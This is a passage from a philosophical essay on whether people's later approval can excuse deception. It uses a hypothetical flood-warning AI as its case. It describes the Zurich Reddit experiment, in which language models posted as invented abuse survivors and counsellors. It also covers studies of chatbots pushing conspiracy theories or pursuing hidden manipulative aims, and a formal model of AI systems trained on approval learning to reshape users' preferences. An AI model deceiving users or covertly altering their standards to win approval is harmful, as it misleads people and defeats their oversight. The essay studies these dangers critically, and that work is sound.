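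Patients can also agree that an admission was justified without being thankful for it. For *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), William Gardner and colleagues interviewed patients at two American hospitals, and interviewed many of them again some weeks after they went home. About half of those who had first said they did not need to be in hospital later decided that they had needed it. Yet their feelings about the stay had not improved, and patients who had felt coerced did not seem grateful, even when they agreed they had needed treatment.

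People can approve of one part of what was done to them and object to another. A patient may accept that the doctors were right about her illness and still resent the way they treated her. A resident might accept that leaving town was the right decision and still object to the lie that got him to leave.

Unlike a deceived public, the patients knew what was happening. They could argue with the doctors at the time and, in England, ask a tribunal to release them. It is hard to say whether this difference would raise or lower the approval rate. Force is more frightening than a false announcement, but the patients did not later have to learn that someone had fooled them. The 40% figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people would approve of a deception. It does show that approval can fall well short of what a benevolent professional might expect, even when the professional has examined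 each person.

### The Reddit experiment

The case closest to the flood warning happened on the discussion site Reddit, where AI systems deceived a public that could not have known. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue them out of it, and award a mark called a delta to anyone who succeeds. The forum had nearly four million members in 2025, and its rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments.

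For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people to post comments written by language models. They wanted to find out how persuasive such comments were in a real argument. They posted more than 1,700 comments, which earned more than 100 deltas. The models based some comments on the original post alone. For others, a second model first read the poster's history on the site and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and political views, so that the reply could be tailored to them.

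The researchers concealed their use of AI, and the models wrote comments posing as a man who had survived statutory rape, a counsellor who worked with victims of abuse, or a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers' instructions to one of the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

In March 2025 the researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators to tell them about the experiment. The plan their university's ethics committee reviewed had included disclosure, so this was a scheduled disclosure in the sense used here. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's members on 26 April.

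The researchers apologised for breaking the rule on AI comments but defended the experiment. They said that a realistic test required users to be unaware, because people behave differently when they know they may be talking to a machine. They considered the question important enough to justify breaking the rule, since others could use the same technology to manipulate elections or spread hatred. They also said that a human had checked each comment for harm before it was posted. Their defence relied mostly on the experiment's benefits, so they did not have to claim that the users would approve. As far as the public record shows, they had not asked any users.

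The moderators rejected nearly all of this. They said people did not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on, and that the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They disputed that the research had needed deception, since other researchers had studied AI persuasion using the forum's old posts, without posting anything there. They also objected that the team had switched from general to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee, and they asked the university to block publication.

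Most users who commented on the announcement were angry, though some thought the experiment had exposed a real danger. These comments are a poor measure of opinion, because people who don't mind have less reason to write. The views of users who had replied to the accounts or awarded them deltas matter most here, but there is no count of how many of them objected. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands.

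The university's position changed under pressure. Its ethics committee first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that it considered the risks minimal, the findings important, and suppressing them disproportionate. After the press reported the story, the university said the committee had warned the researchers in 2024 that the project would be exceptionally challenging, and had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The committee could only advise them. It promised stricter reviews in future, and the researchers decided not to publish.

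In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds between three and six times as often as human ones. Some defenders of the experiment pointed out that the public now knows this, which is a real benefit. But it did not win over the forum's users, as Milgram's explanation apparently won over his volunteers. One possible reason is that Milgram's participants went to a laboratory knowing they were in some kind of study, whereas the Reddit users did not know there was a study. Wilson treats experiments like the Reddit one as a separate difficulty, because no one has a chance to agree to take part. The Reddit users had agreed only to argue with strangers, under a rule that any use of AI had to be disclosed.

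The forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments may be the most important difference. It made the users' anger predictable and their later approval unlikely from the start. The researchers had read the rule, but broke it because they thought the experiment was worth it.

### Does the correction remove the false belief?

Suppose a Reddit user changed her mind about how society treats male victims of rape after reading a survivor's story, and later learned that an AI had made him up. She has to decide how much of her new opinion to keep, but she may have forgotten exactly what the story contributed to it.

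Telling people the truth does not always undo a false belief. In an experiment published in 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. The researchers then revealed that the scores were invented. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs. A longer debriefing, which explained how such impressions outlast the evidence for them, removed most of the effect.

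More recent experiments with language models are more encouraging. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The average rating was about 55. Each person then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points.

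The researchers then told these participants that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. When they repeated the experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o and 814 people, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell by 15.4 after the correction. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That participant's confidence rose to 99% after the misleading conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

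People who heard honest arguments against their theory from the start ended up believing it less than people whom the model misled and then corrected. In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points among those who heard honest arguments from the start and by 5.8 among those who were misled and then corrected. In the second, it fell by 12.9 and 3.2. The comparison is reasonable because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, although one group had two conversations and the other had one. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so on these figures, deceiving people and then correcting them was better than leaving them alone but worse than telling them the truth in the first place.

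The study also corrected people under nearly ideal conditions. The correction came immediately, addressed each false claim, and had to be sat through to finish the study. The town's residents would wait twelve months for theirs. By then, a resident who heard that a flood was certain may have bought insurance, argued with his brother about selling the house, and told his children that the river is dangerous. Once he learns that "certain" meant 30%, he could easily overcorrect and treat the next honest forecast of 30% as no risk.

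Correcting false claims will also miss deception that uses true ones. In a third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information. Only 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were then clearly false, but belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. The model achieved this partly by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To correct this kind of deception, people have to be told what the deceiver left out and why.

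Disclosure seems to work much better while the deception is still going on. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The researchers had given the chatbot a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, 238 participants saw a warning. From then on, they also saw labels on manipulative replies, and could open a label to see which words were manipulative and what hidden aim those words might serve. The other 250 saw an ordinary chat.

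People who had the ordinary chat moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference remained about the same when the researchers adjusted for topic and starting beliefs.

After the conversation, the researchers told both groups that the chatbot had been manipulating them, and what its aim was. They did not measure the belief again, so it is unknown how much of the 15.3 points this late disclosure removed. They did ask again whether people intended to act on at least some of the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, that intention fell from 4.2 to 3.6 among people who had seen no warnings, and from 3.2 to 2.8 among people who had. Those who learned the truth only at the end were therefore still more willing to follow the advice than the others had been before the debriefing. Some of the advice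 may have been sensible anyway, but the late disclosure did not make the two groups equally willing to follow it.

The interface based its warnings on the chatbot's own plan for each manipulative tactic, written before each reply, which is information that real warnings would lack. When the researchers had another model try to detect the tactics from the text alone, it rarely agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. Most of the protection therefore came from access to the deceiver's intentions, which a deceiver still trying to succeed has every reason to hide.

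After the warnings, people went along with the conversation without pushing back in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues caution against treating such ordinary engagement as evidence that someone has consented to being persuaded. If people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them often carry on politely, then the owners can't infer much about approval from residents' silence after a disclosure either.

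### What happens to trust

Trust can rise while a deception lasts. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people's trust in generative AI rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the model misled them, slightly more than it did among people for whom the model argued against the conspiracy. People also rated the misleading model as more informative and more collaborative. They gave these ratings before they learned the truth, so the ratings can't count as later approval.

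People tend to lose trust after learning they were deceived, and they may also come to distrust others who had no part in the deception. Smith and colleagues asked people about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and after the debriefing. Agreement that such assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.0 to 4.5 out of 7 in the group without warnings and from 4.8 to 4.3 in the group with them. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell significantly only in the group with warnings. The warnings therefore protected people's beliefs but not the reputation of other chatbots. The study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, so a little of the decline may have come from answering the same questions twice. The decline also isn't necessarily bad, since people may have been too trusting to begin with.

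The exposure of a CIA deception had bad consequences in Pakistan. In July 2011, two months after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, the press revealed that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign in the town as a cover. A Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, had offered hepatitis B vaccine in the hope of getting DNA from children in the house where the agency suspected bin Laden was hiding. The Pakistani Taliban used the story to claim that vaccination workers were spies and vaccines were a Western plot.

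*In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), by the economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, measured the damage by comparing children due for vaccination before the disclosure with children due after it. The economists made this comparison across districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties, because they expected the Taliban's message to be more persuasive where those parties were popular. For each standard deviation of extra support, roughly the gap between a typical district and the average, vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20%.

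This method compares how far vaccination fell in different districts, so it does not give a total for the country. It also cannot separate the effect of the news about the CIA's ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. The Taliban had for years accused health workers of working for foreign governments, and the ruse gave them a true example. Separating the two effects may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deceive, because a secret that comes out will often reach the public through the deceiver's enemies.

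Nobody seems to have asked the families in Abbottabad whether they approved. Most Americans were surely pleased that bin Laden was dead, and many would have approved of the vaccination ruse, but the doctor had not lied to them. The harm fell largely on children elsewhere in Pakistan. Most of their parents had not been deceived by the campaign either, but they reasonably came to distrust vaccination campaigns because of what had happened to others. In 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover, so the American government apparently concluded that the method did too much harm, whatever anyone thought of the result.

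A favourable vote in the town would therefore not settle whether the deception had done lasting harm. Suppose 80% of the residents approve, but a quarter of the 50,000 people who would have left after an honest warning ignore the next one. Then only 37,500 people leave, and some of those who stay may have voted yes. People in neighbouring towns that use the same system might also ignore the next warning, although they never had a vote.

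### How often did people approve?

Five in six of Milgram's volunteers who replied were glad to have taken part. If that counts as approval, a deceiver who predicted that they would approve would have been right about most of those who replied. No other deception described here has a comparable figure. Receivers in the lottery game accepted lies that clearly gave them more, but resented lies based on a guess. Most of the Reddit users who spoke up objected. Smith and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot's hidden aim was morally wrong, but have not reported the answers.

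We can't infer from these cases how often people are upset to learn they were deceived. Deceptions that upset people are more likely to make the news than ones they don't mind, so famous cases will look worse than the average. Laboratory studies probably have the opposite bias. Participants have volunteered and been paid, they usually come to little harm, and a researcher politely explains why the deception was necessary. A government or company that deceives the public can also explain its reasons, but it can provide few of the other conditions.

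Most of the people who later approved had chosen to take part in something or got what anyone in their place would have wanted. Those who had already refused, as the Reddit forum had in its rules, did not change their minds when they heard the reasons. What people had said they wanted before the deception was a better guide than the deceiver's good intentions, and the forum's rules were public. The flood-warning system has similar evidence, since it predicts that half the town will stay after hearing an honest warning, but it has not collected their reasons.

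## Can a deception produce the approval that later excuses it?

Even if 80% of the residents approved of the flood warning, their approval would be weak evidence that the deception was justified if the deception or its aftermath had shaped their judgement. This is *manufactured approval*. A resident may sincerely think the overstatement was right, but only because of what the system's owners led him to believe.

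### Brainwashed into agreeing

Chwang discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which a mad scientist does things to passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting. If later consent can make an act permissible, the scientist can apparently make anything he does to them permissible.

Chwang agrees that this is cheating. He first treats the victim as someone who has changed his mind, and argues that the opinion he had before the brainwashing counts for more than the one he has after it. But this doesn't help with people who had no earlier opinion, such as children raised in a cult, who may grow up to approve of all their parents' prohibitions. For these cases, Chwang looks at what caused the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's own reasoning, so the consent it produces is worthless, whether it comes before the act or after it. By contrast, the man whom the officer pulls back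 from the unsafe bridge can still make up his own mind about the officer. Chwang leaves defenders of consent to "noodle out" which other causes are legitimate.

Deception doesn't fit well on either side of this line. The officer grabs the man without changing his beliefs, while the mad scientist bypasses his victims' reasoning. A liar lets people reason but gives them a false premise. The man who closed his shop reasoned well from the announcement that a flood was certain. When he approves a year later, he may again be reasoning well, this time from the owners' claim that an honest warning would have left thousands of people to drown. If that claim is false, his approval is no better founded than his decision to close the shop. So whether his approval counts depends not only on his reasoning but also on who supplied the premises and whether he could check them.

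### When power vouches for itself

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle that covers more of these cases. He argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if the acceptance was produced by that same power. He calls this the critical theory principle, after a tradition of social criticism that examines why people accept arrangements that harm them. He thinks the principle is sound but admits that the meaning of "produced by" is hard to decide.

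He had worked out the reasoning behind it in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagines people at the bottom of a hierarchy who believe that it is just. They notice that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group taught it to them. These instructors have the authority to teach it only if the hierarchy is just. They also benefit from the hierarchy, which is enough to explain why they believe in their own authority, whether or not they are right. Once people see this, the teaching no longer gives them a reason to think the hierarchy is just.

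The residents could reason in the same way about the disclosure. After twelve months, the owners tell them that the system lied to them for their own good. The residents now know that the owners are willing to have people deceived for their own benefit, so this comforting explanation might be another lie of the same kind. The owners may be telling the truth, but the residents need some other reason to think so, such as the river authority's measurements or the hospital's records.

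Williams was writing mainly about coercion, and a lie isn't force, but he thought that some ways of forming people's beliefs are coercive, and part of his argument doesn't depend on coercion. In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2022) reads the principle as a ban on circular justification, in which people trust those in power only because those in power have taught them to. He argues that acceptance can be circular even if nobody dominates the people who accept. For example, a government's power can influence its citizens' judgement without being used on them, since they may support the government because they identify with it, and identify with it partly because of how it treats outsiders.

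Aytac presents this as a problem for Williams, who wanted to use the principle to detect domination. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know how much weight to give approval. Suppose the evacuation made the residents proud of how they had looked after each other, and they came to think well of the announcement that started it. Nobody bullied them or tried to win them over. But they would probably feel the same pride if the overstatement had been a mistake, so their approval is poor evidence that it wasn't.

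### Sour grapes

People can also talk themselves into approval. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called this adaptive preference formation, in which people unconsciously adjust what they want to what they can get. He used it against theories that judge social arrangements only by whether people get what they want. On such a theory, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm since he no longer wants them, even though he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them.

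Anyone who learns that they were deceived is in a similar position, because nobody can give them back the choice they lost. A farmer who would have stayed with his animals if he had known the truth might find it easier, a year later, to decide that he had never much wanted to stay.

People can also adapt deliberately. Someone with little money might train herself to enjoy cheap food, and Elster saw nothing wrong with that. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster failed to explain how this differs from the fox's change of mind. The fox's change is unconscious, but that isn't enough to explain the difference, because people don't consciously decide to be hungry or tired either, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy. Colburn's answer is that the fox is subject to covert influence, meaning that he is necessarily unaware of what explains his preference. He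 could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach, whereas the woman can know exactly why she likes cheap food.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that judges a desire by how it developed. Its first condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she done so. Christman also required that nothing had prevented her from reflecting. Without that requirement, a desire implanted by a brainwasher could pass the test if he had first removed his victim's ability to object.

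Williams suggested a similar question about a group's belief: would they give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it? He saw that the answer depends on the standards used to judge the belief. Almost any belief will pass if they judge it by everything they currently believe, but the question adds nothing to the criticism if a critic judges it by completely different standards. He therefore imagined people starting from their own beliefs and questioning them one at a time.

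We can apply these tests to later approval by checking whether people would still approve after learning what led them to approve. Suppose a resident approves of the overstatement after reading the owners' report, then learns that the report left out the 500 people injured on the roads. His approval counts for more than it did before if he still holds it, but if he changes his mind, it depended on the omission.

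### Doesn't education do the same?

Someone might object that these tests reject approval that should count. As the philosopher Haley Richmond has pointed out, nearly all successful parents restrict their children and also teach them the values the children later use to judge those restrictions. A father who makes his daughter brush her teeth also teaches her that health matters, yet her approval at twenty-five seems to count if anyone's does.

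Williams accepts much of this. Pupils often go to school because someone makes them, and a good teacher then wins them over by other means. He describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction". He also accepts that a belief can be sound no matter who caused it or what power they used.

But he thinks that learning mathematics differs from being taught that one's place in a hierarchy is just. People have no obvious reason to teach mathematics unless it is likely to be true, and the lessons show pupils other ways to check whether it is true. The daughter can likewise ask a dentist whether her father was right, so her approval rests on more than his word, even though he influenced it first.

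It is harder to say this about religion or morals, where a child may have no independent way of checking what she learns. Chwang thinks ordinary child-rearing is obviously legitimate and brainwashing obviously isn't, but he doesn't say how to sort the cases in between. Perhaps people's approval of their own upbringing is often weak evidence that it was good. Parents can still be justified, because they have to teach their children something, and a child whose parents tried to teach her no values would be influenced by that too. The flood system's owners can't use this defence, because the system could have announced the 30% figure. Most residents were also adults with opinions of their own, so the owners could have found out what they thought of exaggerated warnings before issuing one.

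The citizens of Plato's city had no such opinions, because they grew up with the noble lie. Williams allows that reasonable people can believe any social order that works and means something to its members must involve large-scale deception, though he hopes they are wrong. If they are right, the noble lie might be defensible because no city can do without one. But the citizens' contentment would not show that the lie was defensible, since the lie was meant to make them content.

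### How much does approval prove?

Manufactured approval can follow a good deception as well as a bad one, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Some hypothetical figures illustrate how much harder.

Suppose that 100 out of 200 deceptions served the people deceived, so the chance that any given one did is 50%. If people judge fairly well, they might approve of 80 of the deceptions that served them and 20 of those that did not. Of the 100 deceptions they approve of, 80 served them, so learning that people approved of a deception raises the chance that it served them from 50% to 80%.

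Now suppose that the deceivers influence people's judgement, and people then approve of 90 of the good deceptions and 80 of the bad ones. Of these 170 approvals, 90 are for good deceptions, so approval raises the chance that a deception was good only from 50% to about 53%. If people approved of good and bad deceptions at the same rate, whether 30% or 95%, the chance would stay at 50%, and their approval would not be evidence that a deception was good.

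Approval multiplies the odds that a deception was good by the ratio between the two rates, so its value as evidence depends on that ratio. In the first case, approval is four times as likely after a good deception as after a bad one, and in the second only 1.125 times as likely. Yet people approve of half the deceptions in the first case and 85% of them in the second. A deceiver may therefore boast of a very high approval rate that is almost no evidence that the deception was good.

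When deceivers influence people's judgement, disapproval is stronger evidence than approval, because people who disapprove do so despite the deceivers' efforts. People still disapprove of 10 good deceptions and 20 bad ones, so their disapproval lowers the chance that a deception was good from 50% to about 33%, whereas approval raises it by only three points.

Often nobody knows whether the deceiver has manipulated people's judgement. If the chance of manipulation is 50% whether the deception was good or bad, the average approval rate is 85% for a good deception and 50% for a bad one, and approval raises the chance that the deception was good to 63%. So a reasonable suspicion of manipulation removes more than half of what approval would otherwise have added to that chance. Asking more residents wouldn't help much, because they all heard the same announcement and read the same report.

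These calculations treat approval as evidence that a deception served people. Someone who thinks approval itself justifies the deception can ignore the calculations but still faces the problem. On that view, a deceiver who can produce approval can produce his own justification, as the mad scientist does.

### Coming round to what has happened

Approval can become less informative even if the deceiver does nothing to encourage it. In three field studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin found that people think better of changes once those changes take effect. In all three studies, people already knew the changes were coming.

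The first study concerned a ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 the following week, and the second group was more positive about it. The groups were small and made up of different people, so this study alone would not be convincing.

In her second study, Laurin surveyed smokers in Ontario about a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. She asked them twice how much of their smoking they did in those places. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) reports that smokers whose second answer came after the law took effect gave a lower figure than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before it took effect did not. Those who answered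 after it took effect seem to have played down how much the law affected them.

For the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their attitudes towards his presidency became more positive once he was in office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. People can become more positive about something and still dislike it, so this kind of shift need not turn objectors into supporters.

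Not every change has this effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage. Whether people think the change is settled also seems to matter. In the experiments in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, compared with another group, people who heard that a restriction was sure to come into effect viewed it more favourably and placed less value on the freedom they would lose. When the restriction was not certain, people reacted in the opposite way.

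If this holds for deceptions, the residents' verdict may depend on whether the owners ask about the last overstatement or about future ones. Residents may come to accept the last one because nobody can change it, but resist letting the system exaggerate again because that is still undecided. A majority could approve of what happened and vote against repeating it. The owners would learn more about what residents will accept from the vote on repeating it.

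Laurin studied policies that other people had imposed. The residents also have their own behaviour to explain, since 40,000 of them left home only because of the lie. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes how people, after acting, make up beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and then often adjust their real ones to match. A man who spent a week in a motel may decide that he has always been careful about floods and would have left after an honest warning too. He would then have little objection to the overstatement, because he would no longer think it changed what he did.

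Even a modest effect of this kind makes approval less informative, though the deceiver hasn't manipulated anyone. Suppose that among the residents who judge fairly well, a quarter of those who would have disapproved come to approve simply because the thing is done. The approval rate rises from 80% to 85% if the deception was good, and from 20% to 40% if it was bad. Approval then raises the chance that the deception was good to 68% instead of 80%.

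### Defending answers they never gave

People can come to defend opinions they never held, which psychologists call choice blindness. In an experiment published in 2012, the researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper form. A hidden patch of paper then reversed the meaning of some of the statements, so that people who had agreed with a view appeared to have rejected it. When the researchers asked them to explain their answers, many noticed nothing and argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. In later experiments, people's attitudes also moved towards the altered answers.

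The owners of the flood system could try the same thing with a letter instead of a trick clipboard. They could write to a resident, "You told us last spring that you would rather have too strong a warning than too weak a one." Even if he had never said this, he might accept it and find reasons for it. People would presumably be harder to fool about something that had cost them a week's income than about a form they had just filled in, but they would also have had a year to forget their views, rather than a few minutes.

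Choice blindness is also a problem for the tests Williams and Christman proposed, because those tests depend on people finding out how they came to think what they do. Someone who can fluently explain an answer he never gave may be just as fluent, and just as wrong, about why he approves of a deception. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that an account of autonomy based on self-reflection seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. It would therefore be unwise to rely on residents' own reports of whether anyone has influenced them.

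Another mechanism is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate. People thought better of the same decision, made on the same information, when the patient lived than when he died. Outcome bias could lead residents to approve of a reckless overstatement just because a flood happened to follow it.

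### Judges who were never deceived

People can't reliably tell where their own approval comes from, so it makes more sense to compare the verdicts of people who have had different influences. The owners could begin by giving the full facts to people in a similar town that has never used the system. If 80% of the residents approved but only 45% of these outsiders did, the difference would suggest that something about living through the deception, or its aftermath, had raised the residents' approval.

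A difference in approval rates between residents and outsiders would not prove that the deception produced the residents' approval. Residents may approve more because they know things that outsiders don't, such as how fast the river rises or how badly people took earlier warnings. They may also approve less because they paid for the motels. If both groups approve at the same rate, they may share a mistake, perhaps because both read the same misleading report.

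The outsiders' judgment also cannot replace the residents' own, for the reasons Clarke gave against letting similar people consent for the participants in an experiment. It can help show how far to trust the residents' approval, but the outsiders were not deceived themselves, so they cannot forgive the deception on the residents' behalf.

An ordinary town nearby would make a more informative comparison than the residents who never believed the announcement, some of whom will be among the 10,000 who stayed. Those residents escaped the deception because they were unlike their neighbours: anyone who ignored an announcement of a certain flood probably distrusted the system already or had a strong reason to stay.

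### Judging before the outcome is known

The owners could reduce outcome bias by collecting verdicts from people who don't know whether the flood came. Residents can't give such a verdict after twelve months because they will know by then. Instead, a small jury from the town could read the plan before the announcement and write down its verdict, or outsiders could later read a file that covers events only up to the announcement.

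The owners could also use the file in an experiment. They could tell one randomly chosen group of outsiders that the flood came and another that it didn't, and later tell both groups what really happened. If 75% of the first group approve and 35% of the second do, the 40-point difference is due to what they were told about the flood, since everything else they read was the same. A third group, told nothing about the outcome, would show what people think of the decision itself.

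A reader who ignores the outcome may miss what the plan left out. If 500 people were injured on the roads, this may have been bad luck, or the owners may have failed to consider what would happen when 90,000 people left at once. A reader who has only the owners' forecasts can't tell which. If the owners overestimated how many people would ignore an honest warning, he will make the same mistake.

Once the jury's members have read the plan, the announcement no longer deceives them, so they too are judging on behalf of people who don't know about it. They may also be unusually willing to keep a secret from their neighbours, which would make them a poor sample of the town.

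### Who writes the account?

Whoever tells the residents about the deception will influence what they think of it, as Milgram's report probably influenced his participants. Rather than write the account themselves, the owners of the flood system could ask a judge or a university to write it, and let residents who had objected to the system comment on a draft. The account should include how many people would have left after an honest warning, whether the owners had considered offering buses, and as much detail about the injuries and closed businesses as about the lives saved.

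The town could also measure how much the author of an account affects approval. Before the vote, it would send the owners' account to a randomly chosen half of the residents and the independent account to the other half. If 80% of the first group and 55% of the second approve, the difference in accounts explains the 25-point gap. The gap wouldn't show which account was fairer, because an author who hated the system could write an account designed to produce disapproval, as the Pakistani Taliban tried to do with the CIA's false vaccination campaign.

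An independent author still has to rely on what the owners recorded and are willing to hand over. Even a complete and fair account would reach the residents a year after the event, when they may already have accepted it or misremembered what they wanted at the time. The account can correct what the owners say about the deception without restoring the judgement residents would have made if they hadn't been deceived.

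Suppose the owners use all three checks at once by having a group of outsiders read an independent account that leaves out the ending. Their verdict would be hard to dismiss as the product of the deception. But the outsiders could have given almost the same verdict before the system spoke, because the owners could have shown them most of what the account contains then. If the owners trust such a group to judge the overstatement, they have no good reason to wait until afterward to ask.

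## What does an AI system learn if it is trained on later approval?

The owners of the flood-warning system could also use the residents' verdicts as training data. After each disclosure, they could record how many people approved and train the system to make announcements that people approve of. The system would try different announcements, and training would make those with high approval more likely, whatever the reason for the approval. This would reinforce announcements that won approval by changing residents' idea of a good warning, as well as those that won it by serving residents well.

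An AI system trained on later approval could end up manufacturing that approval without anyone having had the idea, whereas a human deceiver has to think of it first.

### Standards that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. In their model preferences can change, and the system's own actions can change them. The model has five parts:

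- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
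- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′.

With only one set of standards, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score. But when a person's standards change, she may score the same action differently at different times, so someone has to decide which of her scores count.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer. If it does nothing, he has his original standards at the next step. The outside world never changes, so the scores he gives depend only on the system's action and his standards.

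| Bob's standards | Do nothing | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Altered | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system acts once and Bob judges the result by the standards he ends up with. If it does nothing, the original Bob gives it +10. If it shows him conspiracy theories, the altered Bob gives it +100. The system scores higher by converting him, even though the original Bob would have given that action −100. The gap widens over three rounds of conspiracy theories, for which the altered Bob gives a total of +300 and the original Bob would have given −300.

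Now suppose the system adds up Bob's judgements as they occur. The first exposure scores −100, because the original Bob is still judging it, but each later one scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure scores 100H − 200 and doing nothing scores 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 against −100) and two (20 against 0), but exposure scores higher over three (100 against 30), and its lead grows with each further step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of standards, where the change is permanent. A system that adds up judgements in this way will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the altered person can be kept happier on average than the original could ever be.

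A system that uses only the standards Bob has when it first learns his preferences will leave him alone if he still has his original standards. But if he is already a believer, it will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and if he happens to lose his faith, it will convert him again, whatever he now says. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since the system will have kept him a believer and he will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

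Training the flood-warning system on the residents' eventual verdicts is closest to the first of these methods, which uses the final standards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles it too, because people rate a reply after reading it. A reply can then get a better rating by flattering the reader or hiding something from them.

### Choosing a different judge

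The paper compares eight possible objectives, and a second example shows why most of them fail. In this example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet.

| Standards that count | Best policy for Bob, starting with his original standards | Best policy for Derek, starting with his ambition |
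|---|---|---|
| His final ones | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step, then stop |
| His current ones at each step, added up | Convert him, given three steps or more | Leave him alone |
| His initial ones | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Those he would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| His current ones, using only policies that do not affect how his standards develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
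| His current ones, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| One set chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| All of them, with none rating the policy below inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the first objective, the system keeps Derek writing and stops just before the verdict, apparently because he then regains his old ambition and approves of his years as a poet, though he hated them at the time. A system trained on later approval can therefore gain by choosing when to ask for approval, as well as by changing what people think.

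Two of the objectives leave both men alone because they permit very little. The last one, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, it rejects any policy if another is better by some of those standards and equally good by the rest. In many settings, only inaction passes. For example, a tutor might never be allowed to teach a pupil who would at first rather be left alone.

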